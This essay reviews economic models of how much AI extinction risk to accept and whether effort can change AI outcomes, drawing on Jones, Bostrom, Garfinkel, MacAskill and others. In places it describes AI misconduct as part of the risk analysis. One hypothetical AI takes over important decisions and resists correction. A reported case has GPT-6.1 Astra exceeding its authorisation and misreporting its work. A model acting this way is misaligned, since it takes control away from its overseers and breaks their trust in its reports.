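### How much to spend on lowering the risk

A society that is going to build AI anyway can still pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the same value of $10 million per life. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, a benefit of that size could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response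 to a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, even with no weight on future generations. When he varies the assumptions in simulations, the best level of spending averages above 8% of GDP a year.

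These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's other figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' GDP, but he values eliminating the removable half of the risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The formula appears to count ten years of results from the spending but only one year of its cost. Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so 15.8% would be the right answer for a 10% risk of extinction rather than a 1% risk. The simulated average would also be lower.

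The $100,000 calculation doesn't share this problem, but it gives the value of complete protection, which spending may not be able to achieve. Someone who accepts the 10% median from the latest AI Impacts survey still has a strong case for heavy spending, but someone who puts the risk at 1% needs evidence that spending would reduce it more effectively than it does in Jones's baseline.

### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so little risk

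Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set a much stricter limit on acceptable risk than Jones. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe.) In their preferred case, growth is 1.75% a year without transformative AI and 30% with it, the discount rate is 3%, and γ is 1.5. A planner who wants the best for humanity should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% under these assumptions. (One sentence of the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and discussion give 0.28%.) The limit is 45% under logarithmic utility and about 0.001% at γ = 2.

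Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value of life. Jones scales utility so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption at γ = 1.5. At Jones's $40,000 a year, a year of life is then worth roughly $17 million. With *v* = 430, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 0.5% in the simple formula. Changing only *v* to 6 in their preferred case raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

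So their near-zero tolerance for risk depends on valuing a life at about 70 times the figure used in US policy. That tolerance could still be right, because people may reasonably value humanity's survival far more than the sum of what individuals would pay for their own safety. But an assessor who holds that view should argue for it directly instead of assuming it through the choice of a zero point.

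Growiec and Prettner's treatment of delayed danger is more useful. Jones assumes that if AI kills everyone, it does so without delay. But an AI system could start with good goals, take over important decisions and resist correction when circumstances change, leading to extinction decades later. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, the planner would tolerate a 1.2% chance of this happening after 50 years, on top of a 0.003% immediate risk. The planner would even accept certain extinction if it were at least 196 years away, mainly because a 3% discount rate gives very little weight to anything so distant. If the danger keeps rising as the economy grows, the planner in the preferred case would accept practically none of it.

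They also estimate that, under logarithmic utility, the planner would give up to 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less drastic than it sounds. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven eighths of it is equivalent to reaching each level of consumption about seven years later. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what people should pay today, before any such growth has begun.

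### Launching superintelligence at the right time

Of the recent writers, Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives furthest. His simplest model, which counts only people alive today, allows a risk of up to about 97% in exchange for much longer lives. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is safe. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book, had already noted that concern for existing people favours speed.

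The surgery analogy assumes that extra years keep their value. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 83%. That is still very high, so diminishing returns alone do little to weaken the argument.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, delaying the launch of powerful AI gives safety work time to gradually lower the risk, but people continue to die of other causes. In a rough version of this tradeoff, people have an average of 40 years left, so about 2.5% die each year. Suppose the risk of launching now is 50%, and each year of safety work cuts it by a tenth. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a proportional gain of 10%, which far outweighs the 2.5% of people who die in the meantime. Once the risk has fallen to 20%, another year raises the chance of success only from 80% to 82%. This proportional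 gain of 2.5% just balances the deaths, so the best time to launch is after about nine years.

If safety work halved the risk every year, the best delay would be between three and four years, because the risk would soon be too low for further waiting to help. If it cut the risk by only 1% a year, any delay would lose more lives than it saved. Bostrom also finds that very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens the best delay, because the centuries that AI might add then count for less. A better quality of life after AI shortens it, but making life thousands of times better shortens it only slightly more than a modest improvement does.

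In many cases Bostrom prefers to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's models favour long delays for some combinations of high risk and slow progress, but they generally favour little delay because they count only the people who might die while waiting.

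### Counting future generations

Adding future people to the calculation can lower the acceptable risk enormously, though their number alone doesn't do it. Suppose AI would make every later generation better off in the same proportion as this one. Then both the potential gain and the potential loss grow with the number of people, and the cutoff stays where it was. The cutoff falls when later generations would have prospered without AI, because then they stand to lose everything and gain nothing. If their lives are worth *F* in the same units as *v*, the condition becomes

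*d* ≤ *g* / (*v* + *g* + *F*)

The cutoff is 28% if *v* is 6, *F* is zero, consumption increases tenfold and utility is logarithmic. If the lives of future generations are worth a hundred times those of the present generation, *F* is 600 and the cutoff falls to about 0.4%.

Jones finds the same effect when he gives more weight to the future. For AI that makes consumption infinite but doesn't lengthen lives, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (after allowing for births) reduces the cutoff at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cutoff falls to zero as the total discount rate, including deaths, approaches zero. An ordinary economy would eventually become rich too, so adopting AI would risk an endless future to get rich sooner.

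If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Jones explains that future people would benefit from longer lives too. But his model keeps the birth rate the same, so longer lives also make the population grow faster permanently. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare accepts a 50% risk of extinction. If space or resources kept the population the same size with or without AI, people would live longer but fewer would be born, so neither total welfare nor the acceptable risk would rise. Counting future generations can therefore justify accepting less risk or more, depending on whether longer lives add to the population or replace births.

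Greater patience doesn't always favor caution in Growiec and Prettner's results either. Under logarithmic utility, lowering their discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable immediate risk from 45% to 88%, because rapid growth keeps adding value indefinitely. At γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%.

Extinction may also be worse than the sum of individual deaths. In Jones's calculations, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, because if 10% of people die, the survivors can rebuild and have children. Jones acknowledges that this could justify lower cutoffs.

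Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that giving full weight to the interests of people who don't exist yet would require reducing existential risk even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices, which democratic governments can't demand. But they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments use for road safety, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that even humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few percent. These results don't give an agreed number for acceptable risk, but they show that most of the disagreement is about the value of survival and the alternative to AI rather than the arithmetic of risk.

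### Gambles that humanity repeats

A risk that is acceptable once may be disastrous if taken repeatedly. If each gamble carries a 10% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving ten of them is 35%, and the chance of surviving twenty is 12%.

Gamblers face a similar problem. Suppose a bet doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. A player who stakes everything ten times has an expected final wealth of 6.2 times the starting amount, the highest of any strategy, but only a 0.6% chance of finishing with any money at all. Under the Kelly criterion, named after the engineer John Kelly, the player instead stakes a fixed share of their wealth on each bet, in this case 20%. A player who does this and wins 60 of 100 bets ends up with about 7.5 times their starting money. Over enough bets, a player who follows the Kelly criterion will almost certainly end up richer than one who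 stakes any other fixed share.

Some people conclude from the Kelly criterion that humanity should never accept a technology that could destroy it, however good the odds, because that means staking everything. Critics reply that the criterion maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so it follows from expected-value reasoning if value is logarithmic in wealth, but someone who values each dollar equally has no reason to use it. They add that it concerns how much to stake, and that developers can divide AI into many smaller projects, learn from each and expand only if the early ones go well. They also argue that humanity, unlike a gambler who can leave the casino with the remaining money, can't be sure of keeping what it has by refusing AI, because a rival may build it or another danger may strike first.

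The reply about smaller projects works only if humanity can survive an early failure. Dividing the work doesn't protect anyone if every project carries its own chance of extinction.

The cutoff formula shows when repeated gambles lead to ruin. Suppose AI offers a series of tenfold increases in consumption, each with its own independent extinction risk, and humanity accepts each one at the highest risk the formula allows. Under logarithmic utility, the limit is 28% for the first gamble, 22% for the second and 18% for the third. The chance of surviving *n* gambles is 6 / (6 + 2.3*n*), or about 46% after three and 21% after ten, and it approaches zero as the gambles continue. At γ = 2, the limits fall from 13% to 1.3% to 0.13%, because people who are already rich have little left to gain. The total extinction risk then stays below 1 in 7, however many gambles humanity takes.

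A planner with logarithmic utility is therefore willing to keep gambling until humanity is almost certainly extinct, even though each gamble looks sensible at the time. This near-certainty assumes that the risks are independent. If a first success shows that AI is easy to control, later risks will be lower, and compounding the first risk over every gamble would overstate the danger.

### What tail measures add

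Variance doesn't show whether a wide spread comes from many moderate losses or from one rare catastrophe. Banks face the same problem with their investments, so they often examine the worst part of the distribution separately. Value at risk is the loss at a chosen percentile, such as the fifth. Conditional value at risk is the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The table reports both as outcomes in points, so a negative number is a loss.

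| Technology | Standard deviation | Fifth percentile | Average of worst 5% | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | about 110 | −125 | −125 | −125 |
| C | about 110 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Rare disaster | about 99 | +20 | −180 | −980 |
| Bell curve with B's mean and standard deviation | about 110 | −171 | −217 | −283 |

The fifth percentile for the rare disaster is a gain of 20 points, because the disaster has a probability of only 1%. A regulator who checked only this figure would approve the technology as harmless. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes includes the disaster and is (0.01 × −980 + 0.04 × 20) / 0.05 = −180.

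Conditional value at risk depends on how much of the distribution the assessor includes. For the worst 10% of cases, the average is −80 for the rare disaster and −125 for B, so B looks more dangerous. The two are equal at about 6.9%, and for the worst 5% the order is reversed. Readers can see this reversal if the assessor reports several levels. An assessor who reports only one can pick the level that favours the technology they prefer.

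Tail measures also require reliable probabilities for the events people know least about. If the probability of the rare disaster is 2% instead of 1%, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes falls from −180 to −380 and the expected value falls from 10 to 0.

None of these measures includes the benefits, so a government needs a rule for weighing benefits against the worst outcomes. It could set a ceiling on the probability of extinction and choose the option with the highest expected value among those below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1%, it would reject a cure for ageing that carried a 1.01% risk, even if the best option left was a slightly better search engine with a 0.99% risk. A ceiling is still easier to enforce than a calculation that developers can adjust by promising larger benefits. But it works only if at least one option falls below it, and even a world without AI may carry more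 than a 1% risk of extinction.

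## Where effort can change the outcome

A government that dislikes a technology's odds can refuse the technology or try to improve the odds. Leverage is the ability to improve them foreseeably and with lasting effect. AI's likely effects may be enormous and uncertain but still beyond anyone's control, so their size alone doesn't make them worth trying to steer, though many people think it does.

### The argument from large impacts

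Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists six arguments for working on AI safety, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest. Five describe particular dangers, such as AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. The other, the argument from large impacts mentioned earlier, is that we should research how to direct AI's effects simply because they will be so large, whatever form they take.

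AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) reconstructs it in five steps:

1. Advanced AI is likely to have a large impact when it arrives, compared with other developments.
2. It is therefore more likely than other developments to affect humanity's long-term path.
3. Developments with large effects on the future are more likely to be worth influencing, other things being equal.
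4. Some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI currently looks tractable.
5. So advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

Step 3 implicitly depends on a spread of possible outcomes, because no one could influence a large effect that would be the same whatever anyone did. Step 4 is the most important and has the least support.

Ngo gives a weak and a strong version of the argument. In the weak version, AI will bring an economic jump at least as big as the industrial revolution. In the strong version, AI will make humans the second most intelligent species, and more intelligent entities will control the future unless people find a reliable way to prevent it. AI Impacts treats the strong version as a separate argument. It is less about the spread of possible outcomes, because a bad outcome is the default. It also faces different objections, such as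 the point that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists several objections to the general argument. It isn't clear what counts as one development, and a large enough bundle of technologies will always have large effects. For example, ending electricity production would change the world enormously, but nobody calls electricity producers an existential risk for that reason. The baseline is also unclear. The difference between a world with AI and a world that never gets it may be a poor measure of the value of influencing how AI develops.

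The most practical objection concerns comparisons between large issues. Scale helps rule out trivial uses of time, such as spending half an hour choosing a flavour of jam, but it is much less useful for choosing between work on AI and work on better institutions, where both issues are vast and one person's effect is tiny. AI Impacts therefore thinks an assessor should put a number on how easy each issue is to influence. Suppose a team could shift the probability by 0.001 percentage points in a problem with 225 points at stake, or by one percentage point in a problem with 2 points at stake. The smaller problem is the better choice, because the expected gain is 0.02 points rather than 0.00225.

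### What a shift in the odds is worth

Moving one percentage point of probability from the bad outcome to the good one raises the expected value of both B and C by 2.25 points, because each has outcomes 225 points apart. The same shift does not change A's expected value.

C shows that effort can matter even when the direction of the impact is certain. Perfect information about C is worth nothing, but making its better outcome more likely is worth as much as it is for B. Decision analysts measure this benefit separately from the value of information and call it the value of control. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2016) describes it as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to set the probabilities of an uncertain variable as favorably as possible. A wizard who could guarantee B's good outcome would raise its value from 10 to 100.

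| Technology | Standard deviation | Moving one percentage point | Perfect information | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | about 110 | 2.25 | 50 | 90 |
| C | about 110 | 2.25 | 0 | 90 |
| Rare disaster | about 99 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 |

The rare disaster has a slightly smaller standard deviation than B, but each percentage point of probability shifted to the good outcome is worth over four times as much. With two outcomes, the standard deviation is the gap between them times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the good one, so it can be modest despite a huge gap if *p* is close to 1. The rare disaster has only one percentage point of risk to remove, though, so full control is worth 10 points, compared with 90 for B.

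Control is usually worth at least as much as information. *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook chapter, gives an exception. Someone who can't see whether there is a fire uses smoke to decide whether to report one. If they control the smoke, it is no longer evidence of a fire, and their expected score falls from −22.6 to −23.2.

### Steerable and unsteerable variance

A wide spread of outcomes isn't enough to give anyone leverage. Suppose B's outcome depends entirely on a fact of nature that nobody can change. B's standard deviation is still 110 points, and learning the fact might still be useful, but no effort could improve the odds. Similarly, MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that a high extinction risk that nobody could reduce would be of historical interest but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

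Effort can also change the outcome when the spread is narrow. If a technology is certain to lower the outcome by 50 points unless someone intervenes, the forecast without intervention has zero variance, but preventing the loss would gain 50 points. Even if the forecast included a 1% chance of successful prevention, its standard deviation would be only about 5 points.

An assessor can separate the uncertainty that people's choices would resolve from the rest with the law of total variance, which earlier separated disagreement from individual uncertainty:

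total variance = variance between the expected values of the choices (steerable) + average variance that remains once the choice is known (unsteerable)

Suppose B's developers are equally likely to adopt a safety practice or not, and B goes well with probability 0.8 if they adopt it and 0.4 if they don't. The assessors were split between the same two forecasts, so the expected values are again 55 and −35. The variance between them is again 2,025, one sixth of the total, and only this sixth is a reason to act. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption from 50% to 60% would increase the expected value by 0.1 × 90 = 9 points.

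Steerable variance doesn't measure leverage. It is about 385 whether the chance of adoption is 95% or 5%, but a campaign could add at most 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 points in the first case and 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 points in the second. An assessor also needs to know which choice people are likely to make and how much effort it would take to change it.

The split can also miss opportunities that depend on research. Suppose B has one of two equally likely weaknesses, and its designers must choose between two safety methods without knowing which weakness it has. The right method guarantees the good outcome, worth 100, while the wrong one leaves only a 0.2 chance of it, for an expected value of −80. Each method is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−80) = 10 on average, so the choice between them has no steerable variance. Research that identified the weakness would raise B's expected value from 10 to 100.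 Ngo's argument best fits this kind of case, because the first step is to find out how to direct the impact.

New options can also let people influence a factor they couldn't influence before. Shachter and Heckerman call a variable unresponsive to a decision if its value would be the same whatever people decided. A patient's genes are unresponsive to the choice of drug, but gene therapy can change them. So an assessor's claim that part of AI's impact is beyond human control applies only to a particular list of possible actions.

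Even if an outcome depends entirely on human choices, most people may have no influence over it. A commenter on the forum post *A Toy Model of Hingeyness* describes a game in which eleven people take turns choosing 0 or 1, and everyone wins if the number of ones is odd. Each player can see the earlier moves, so the eleventh decides the result regardless of what the others chose. The first player faces a wide range of outcomes but can't influence which one occurs, except perhaps by persuading the eleventh.

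Ignorance can have the same effect. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped humanity's whole future but couldn't have known it. He calls such a time "pivotal" but not "influential", because the hunter-gatherer couldn't deliberately use the opportunity to do good.

### The Englishman of 1780

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, accepts most of the premises behind the case for working on AI. He agrees that there are strong reasons to care about effects on future generations, that technology will probably make the distant future very different, and that AI is likely to be among the most transformative technologies. But he denies that these premises imply people should work on AI. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, but it is hard to imagine what an individual could have done early in their development to have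 a lasting and foreseeably good effect.

His main example is an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well for people today. Even if the Englishman had foreseen how large the change would be, it isn't clear that he could have done much. Leverage requires an outcome that could go either way and is likely to last once settled, and people must be able to foresee whether its results will be good or bad. A large change doesn't necessarily meet any of these conditions.

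*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) divides lasting influence into three factors. Significance is the average value a feature of the world adds per unit of time, persistence is how long the feature lasts, and contingency is roughly how far it depends on the action in question rather than arising anyway. Suppose mechanised industry adds 2 points of value a year for 200 years, but one inventor's work makes only a 1% difference to whether the world has it in any given year. The inventor's contribution is 2 × 200 × 0.01 = 4 points, although industry as a whole is worth 400.

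The objection is strong against the general inference that people can influence a change because it is large, but it doesn't show that nobody in the 1780s had such influence. The framers wrote the US Constitution in 1787, and Garfinkel himself mentions its design as a decision that seems to have had effects for centuries. The best opportunities for influence during a technological revolution may therefore lie more in laws and institutions than in the technology.

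An audience member suggested that AI is different because it can solve problems itself. Garfinkel agreed that people might eventually hand over so much responsibility to machines that they could never take it back. But he didn't expect that to happen soon, and he doubted that anyone today could do much to shape the handover if it took a thousand years.

### Speed and concentrated power

Ngo replies that AI will develop faster than industry did. Power will therefore be more concentrated during the transition, which should make its long-term effects easier to influence. Someone concerned about AI may need to change how only a few companies and governments act, whereas the Englishman would have had to affect thousands of factories, mines and workshops over many decades.

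Speed can also make influence harder. *Ten arguments* includes the worry that events could move too fast for people to make meaningful choices, since good choices take time, though AI Impacts notes that AI may also speed up human decision-making. Concentration of power gives people with access to those in power more leverage and everyone else less. MacAskill makes a similar point with the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic, who gains little from living at an influential time if the opportunities are out of reach.

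Timing also matters because resources can grow while people wait. MacAskill calculates that money earning 5% a year would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so an altruist needs a strong reason to spend it now. In 2020 he thought there were good arguments that this century is unusually influential, but not good enough to make it likely to be the most influential ever. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of the main arguments for that conclusion and finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous. A fast AI transition would weaken the case for waiting, since money that arrives after the important decisions can't affect them. MacAskill has since put the chance of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, starting within ten years at over one in three, in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better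 other than preventing the risk of extinction?*

### Instability

Garfinkel considers three ways work on AI might have lasting effects. The first is through political instability. Competition over AI could shift power between countries, favour attack over defence, or cause leaders to misread their rivals. It could also damage domestic institutions or help terrorists. Any of these might raise the risk of war between great powers.

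He has two doubts. Researchers had done so little work on the question that nobody could say whether AI would be destabilising, and even a mid-sized war might not affect the distant future. He thinks it is possible to set a lower bound on the risk from nuclear weapons, because nuclear war has nearly happened and it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover. He knows of no lower bound for AI that he could hold with similar confidence.

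Events in 2026 support the first part of the instability argument, that states will compete for control of AI. An interview in Persuasion discusses how the US government designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over restrictions on how its technology could be used. That label usually applies to companies such as Huawei. Governments evidently consider AI important enough to fight their own companies over it, but a domestic dispute is weak evidence about war between countries.

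Rivalry could also spread to related technologies. The research organisation Forethought published a conversation in which two researchers discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They consider whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back. Garfinkel worries about this kind of power shift, but this example is a projection and depends on rockets as well as AI.

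AI could also make conflict less likely. A commenter on *Ten arguments* suggests that AI could find treaty violations in satellite images. An AI inspector with an open design could also watch a weapons laboratory and report only violations, so a country could accept inspection without revealing its secrets. If such inspectors worked, early effort on them could have a large effect on the risk of conflict. AI Impacts itself thinks it is unclear how AI will affect the world's many competitive situations.

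### Lock-in

The second way effort can change the outcome is by influencing a decision about AI that lasts for centuries. Garfinkel accepts that the outcome of the Second World War and the choice of major religions have had very long-lasting effects. But he finds few examples that lasted hundreds of years, and even fewer in which people could have predicted what would be good to preserve. He thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely soon. Karnofsky, who finds lock-in plausible, later conceded in *Weak point in most important century* that no in-depth technical report supported his case for it.

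MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the limits that kept past rulers from controlling the distant future. Those rulers died, their successors held different values, and rivals or new technologies overturned their plans. With advanced AI, a dominant government could train a system to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of the army and police. Copies stored in many places would protect the system from destruction, and officials could reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals.

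Such a regime could gain permanent control in stages. If it could secure power for ten years, it could use that time to develop ways of securing the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On this account, the decisive moment could come well before the technology for permanent control exists, and efforts to prevent lock-in would have to start even earlier.

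MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If the future's variance were the same as B's, it would fall by 4,050. By the law of total variance, the expected value at the end of the century would then have a standard deviation of about 64 points as seen from today. That is a lot of uncertainty to resolve in one century, but people can't influence all of it. Luck will decide some of the outcome, and MacAskill's figure doesn't separate that part from what people could foreseeably influence.

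MacAskill also questions the common view that only preventing extinction has lasting effects. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Taking both chances as 50%, the probability that the region would stay empty is only 25%. If the replacements would be just as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less in the long run than it seems. People who think preventing extinction matters more than this must believe that human civilisation would be better than its replacements. MacAskill argues that they then have no strong reason to refuse to compare different human futures in the same way.

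AI policy has so far been easy to reverse. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of Canada's AI strategy task force reports being one of only four of its thirty members focused on safety. A few years earlier, Elon Musk was calling for a pause and the Biden administration was drafting an "AI Bill of Rights". This reversal supports Garfinkel's doubt that anyone will lock in important decisions soon. It is also discouraging for anyone hoping to influence the distant future through today's regulations, which may not last.

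One response is to invest in the ability to decide later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building their capacity to act. This has option value if governments still have time to use that capacity, but it could fail if power becomes concentrated before they are ready. Joshua Achiam describes a more relaxed view in which many AI systems develop gradually and the effects of sudden changes fade over time. If that view is right, no single decision about AI matters as much as MacAskill thinks, but a broad shift in scientists' attention toward safety could still help.

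### Accidents

Garfinkel's third route is an accident serious enough to derail civilisation. In the standard scenario of the time, one system suddenly became far more capable than any other, and its designers gave it a simple goal. A factory owner might tell it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would take over the world's resources to do so.

He found this hard to connect with real AI. It wasn't clear to him why one system would make such a jump. Developers usually shape a system's behaviour while it is learning, rather than giving it a goal once it is finished. Systems could also learn subtle behaviour that nobody could specify exactly, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter. He added that he wasn't a technical researcher, and that many AI researchers who heard the arguments found them implausible.

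Language models learn a great deal from text about what people want, so the difficulty of writing those wishes down matters less than it once seemed to. But a system can understand what people want without trying to do it. Ngo calls this the target loading problem and compares it to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who care about many other things.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work. This was a safety problem in a real product, and it arose without a sudden jump in capability or a goal like maximising paperclips. Tests revealed the behaviour before release, which gave the developers some control over the outcome.

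The case gives little reason to expect permanent harm, because OpenAI could still withhold the model. But it doesn't show whether the same tests would work on a system much better at hiding its behaviour. For someone concerned with the distant future, the value of accident prevention depends on whether failures remain small enough to detect and correct.

### Why Garfinkel still thought the work promising

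Despite these doubts, Garfinkel ended his talk fairly optimistic. He knew of no area where work was very likely to improve the distant future, so work on AI only had to compare well with other uncertain options. He thought it offered at least plausible ways to have an influence and was extremely neglected, with probably fewer than a hundred people in the world working on technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind.

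He kept this view as the field grew. In 2020, 80,000 Hours reported that he considered work on AI among the very best ways to improve the long-term future, but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and careers they had attracted. He now runs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and in its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) he writes that GovAI's work "has never been more important" and describes plans for a larger presence in Washington. As its head, he isn't an independent judge of its importance, and such expansion also makes the field less neglected than it was in 2018.

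Both Garfinkel and Ngo warn about people keeping a conclusion but changing their reasons for it. Garfinkel calls this "justification drift" and admits that he has done it himself, moving from worrying mainly about accidents to worrying more about instability. Ngo sees it as a possible sign of motivated reasoning. But he adds that people in the 1930s could have feared nuclear weapons for several reasons, including deliberate use, accidents and a runaway chain reaction, and their overall concern would have been justified even though some of those reasons now seem silly. A funder can accept several possible routes to harm as grounds for research, but before paying for a particular project, it needs to know which choice the project would change, by how much, and why the effect would last.

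## When an intervention might do harm

Uncertainty about whether AI will turn out well is separate from uncertainty about whether a given attempt to improve the outcome will help. The first can be a reason to work on AI, but the second undermines that reason, because the attempt may make the outcome worse.

Suppose a safety project raises the probability of B's good outcome by 2 percentage points if it helps and lowers it by 2 if it backfires. Each percentage point is worth 2.25, so the project gains or loses 4.5 points of value. If it always helped, its expected gain would be 4.5. With a 0.55 chance of helping, the expected gain is 0.55 × 4.5 − 0.45 × 4.5 = 0.45, only a tenth as much. For any chance *p* of helping,

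expected gain = 9*p* − 4.5

This turns negative once *p* falls below one half.

If the project lowers the odds by 3 percentage points when it backfires, instead of 2, it needs a 60% chance of helping to break even. It also has to beat other uses of the money. If the same budget could gain 1 point elsewhere for certain, the original project needs about a 61% chance of helping to match that.

A small increase in *p*, the chance that a project helps, can greatly raise its expected gain. Doubling the project's size would raise the gain from 0.45 to 0.9, but raising *p* from 0.55 to 0.65 would raise it to 1.35. A funder may therefore do better by looking for ways a project could go wrong than by making it bigger.

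### How safety work can backfire

Safety work can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. The forum essay *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* gives the example of Open Philanthropy's early grant of millions of dollars to OpenAI. The essay suggests that the grant may have increased the risk of extinction by helping to build a developer whose commitment to safety is unclear. This is hard to check, because OpenAI might have grown just as fast without the grant, or a less careful company might have taken its place. The example therefore shows only that a well-meant grant could plausibly have done harm.

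A safety method can also work as intended and still do harm by giving false assurance. Take the version of B whose bad outcome is −175, so that its expected value is −10. Suppose a new method raises the chance of the good outcome from 60% to 62%, which improves the expected value to −4.5. If the method also raises the probability that the company launches from 0.2 to 0.6, the overall expected value falls from 0.2 × (−10) = −2 to 0.6 × (−4.5) = −2.7, even though the product is safer.

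Warnings can provoke a race. A government told that advanced AI will decide who dominates the world may conclude that it must build the technology first. If the resulting haste raises the probability of B's bad outcome from 0.4 to 0.5, the loss is 22.5 points. A campaign otherwise certain to gain 4.5 points would be a mistake if it had more than a 20% chance of starting such a race.

Nobody has measured how often these things happen. In the 2021 forum discussion *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, MichaelStJules quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who said that whenever he looked into an AI-related intervention he found it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". Muehlhauser therefore ended up mostly funding work that builds knowledge and trains people. His assessment is close to the 0.55 in the example, but it is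 one grantmaker's judgement of proposals. Steven Byrnes (steve2152), an AI safety researcher, replied that Muehlhauser mostly works on governance, and that technical research may have a better record.

### The risk of vast suffering

MichaelStJules opened that discussion with a more unusual worry about "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI system that wiped out humanity and had no interest in conscious beings might create no suffering, whereas a system with almost the right goals would understand suffering and might create many minds that could suffer. A programming error could reverse its goals, or a hostile system could threaten the beings it cares about. Safety work might therefore lead to vast suffering instead of a future without conscious beings.

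Byrnes compares building AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye is a future that people want, some other parts of the board are futures full of suffering, and missing the board means a universe without conscious life. In the table, the bullseye is worth +100 points and the rest of the board averages −200. Missing the board is worth zero to someone who cares only about the suffering and happiness that exist, and −125 to someone who counts extinction as a loss.

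| Aim | Miss | Rest of board | Bullseye | Expected value if a miss scores 0 | Expected value if a miss scores −125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90% | 8% | 2% | −14 | −126.5 |
| Poor, then improved | 50% | 30% | 20% | −40 | −102.5 |
| Fair | 0% | 80% | 20% | −140 | −140 |
| Fair, then improved | 0% | 60% | 40% | −80 | −80 |

Better aim does harm only in the first two rows, and only if a miss scores zero. Byrnes thinks the last two rows are more realistic, because every developer wants AI to do roughly what they intend, and obvious techniques will achieve at least that. He adds that this depends on the kind of AI he expects, and that other designs could fail more randomly. He also disclosed that working in the field gives him a conflict of interest.

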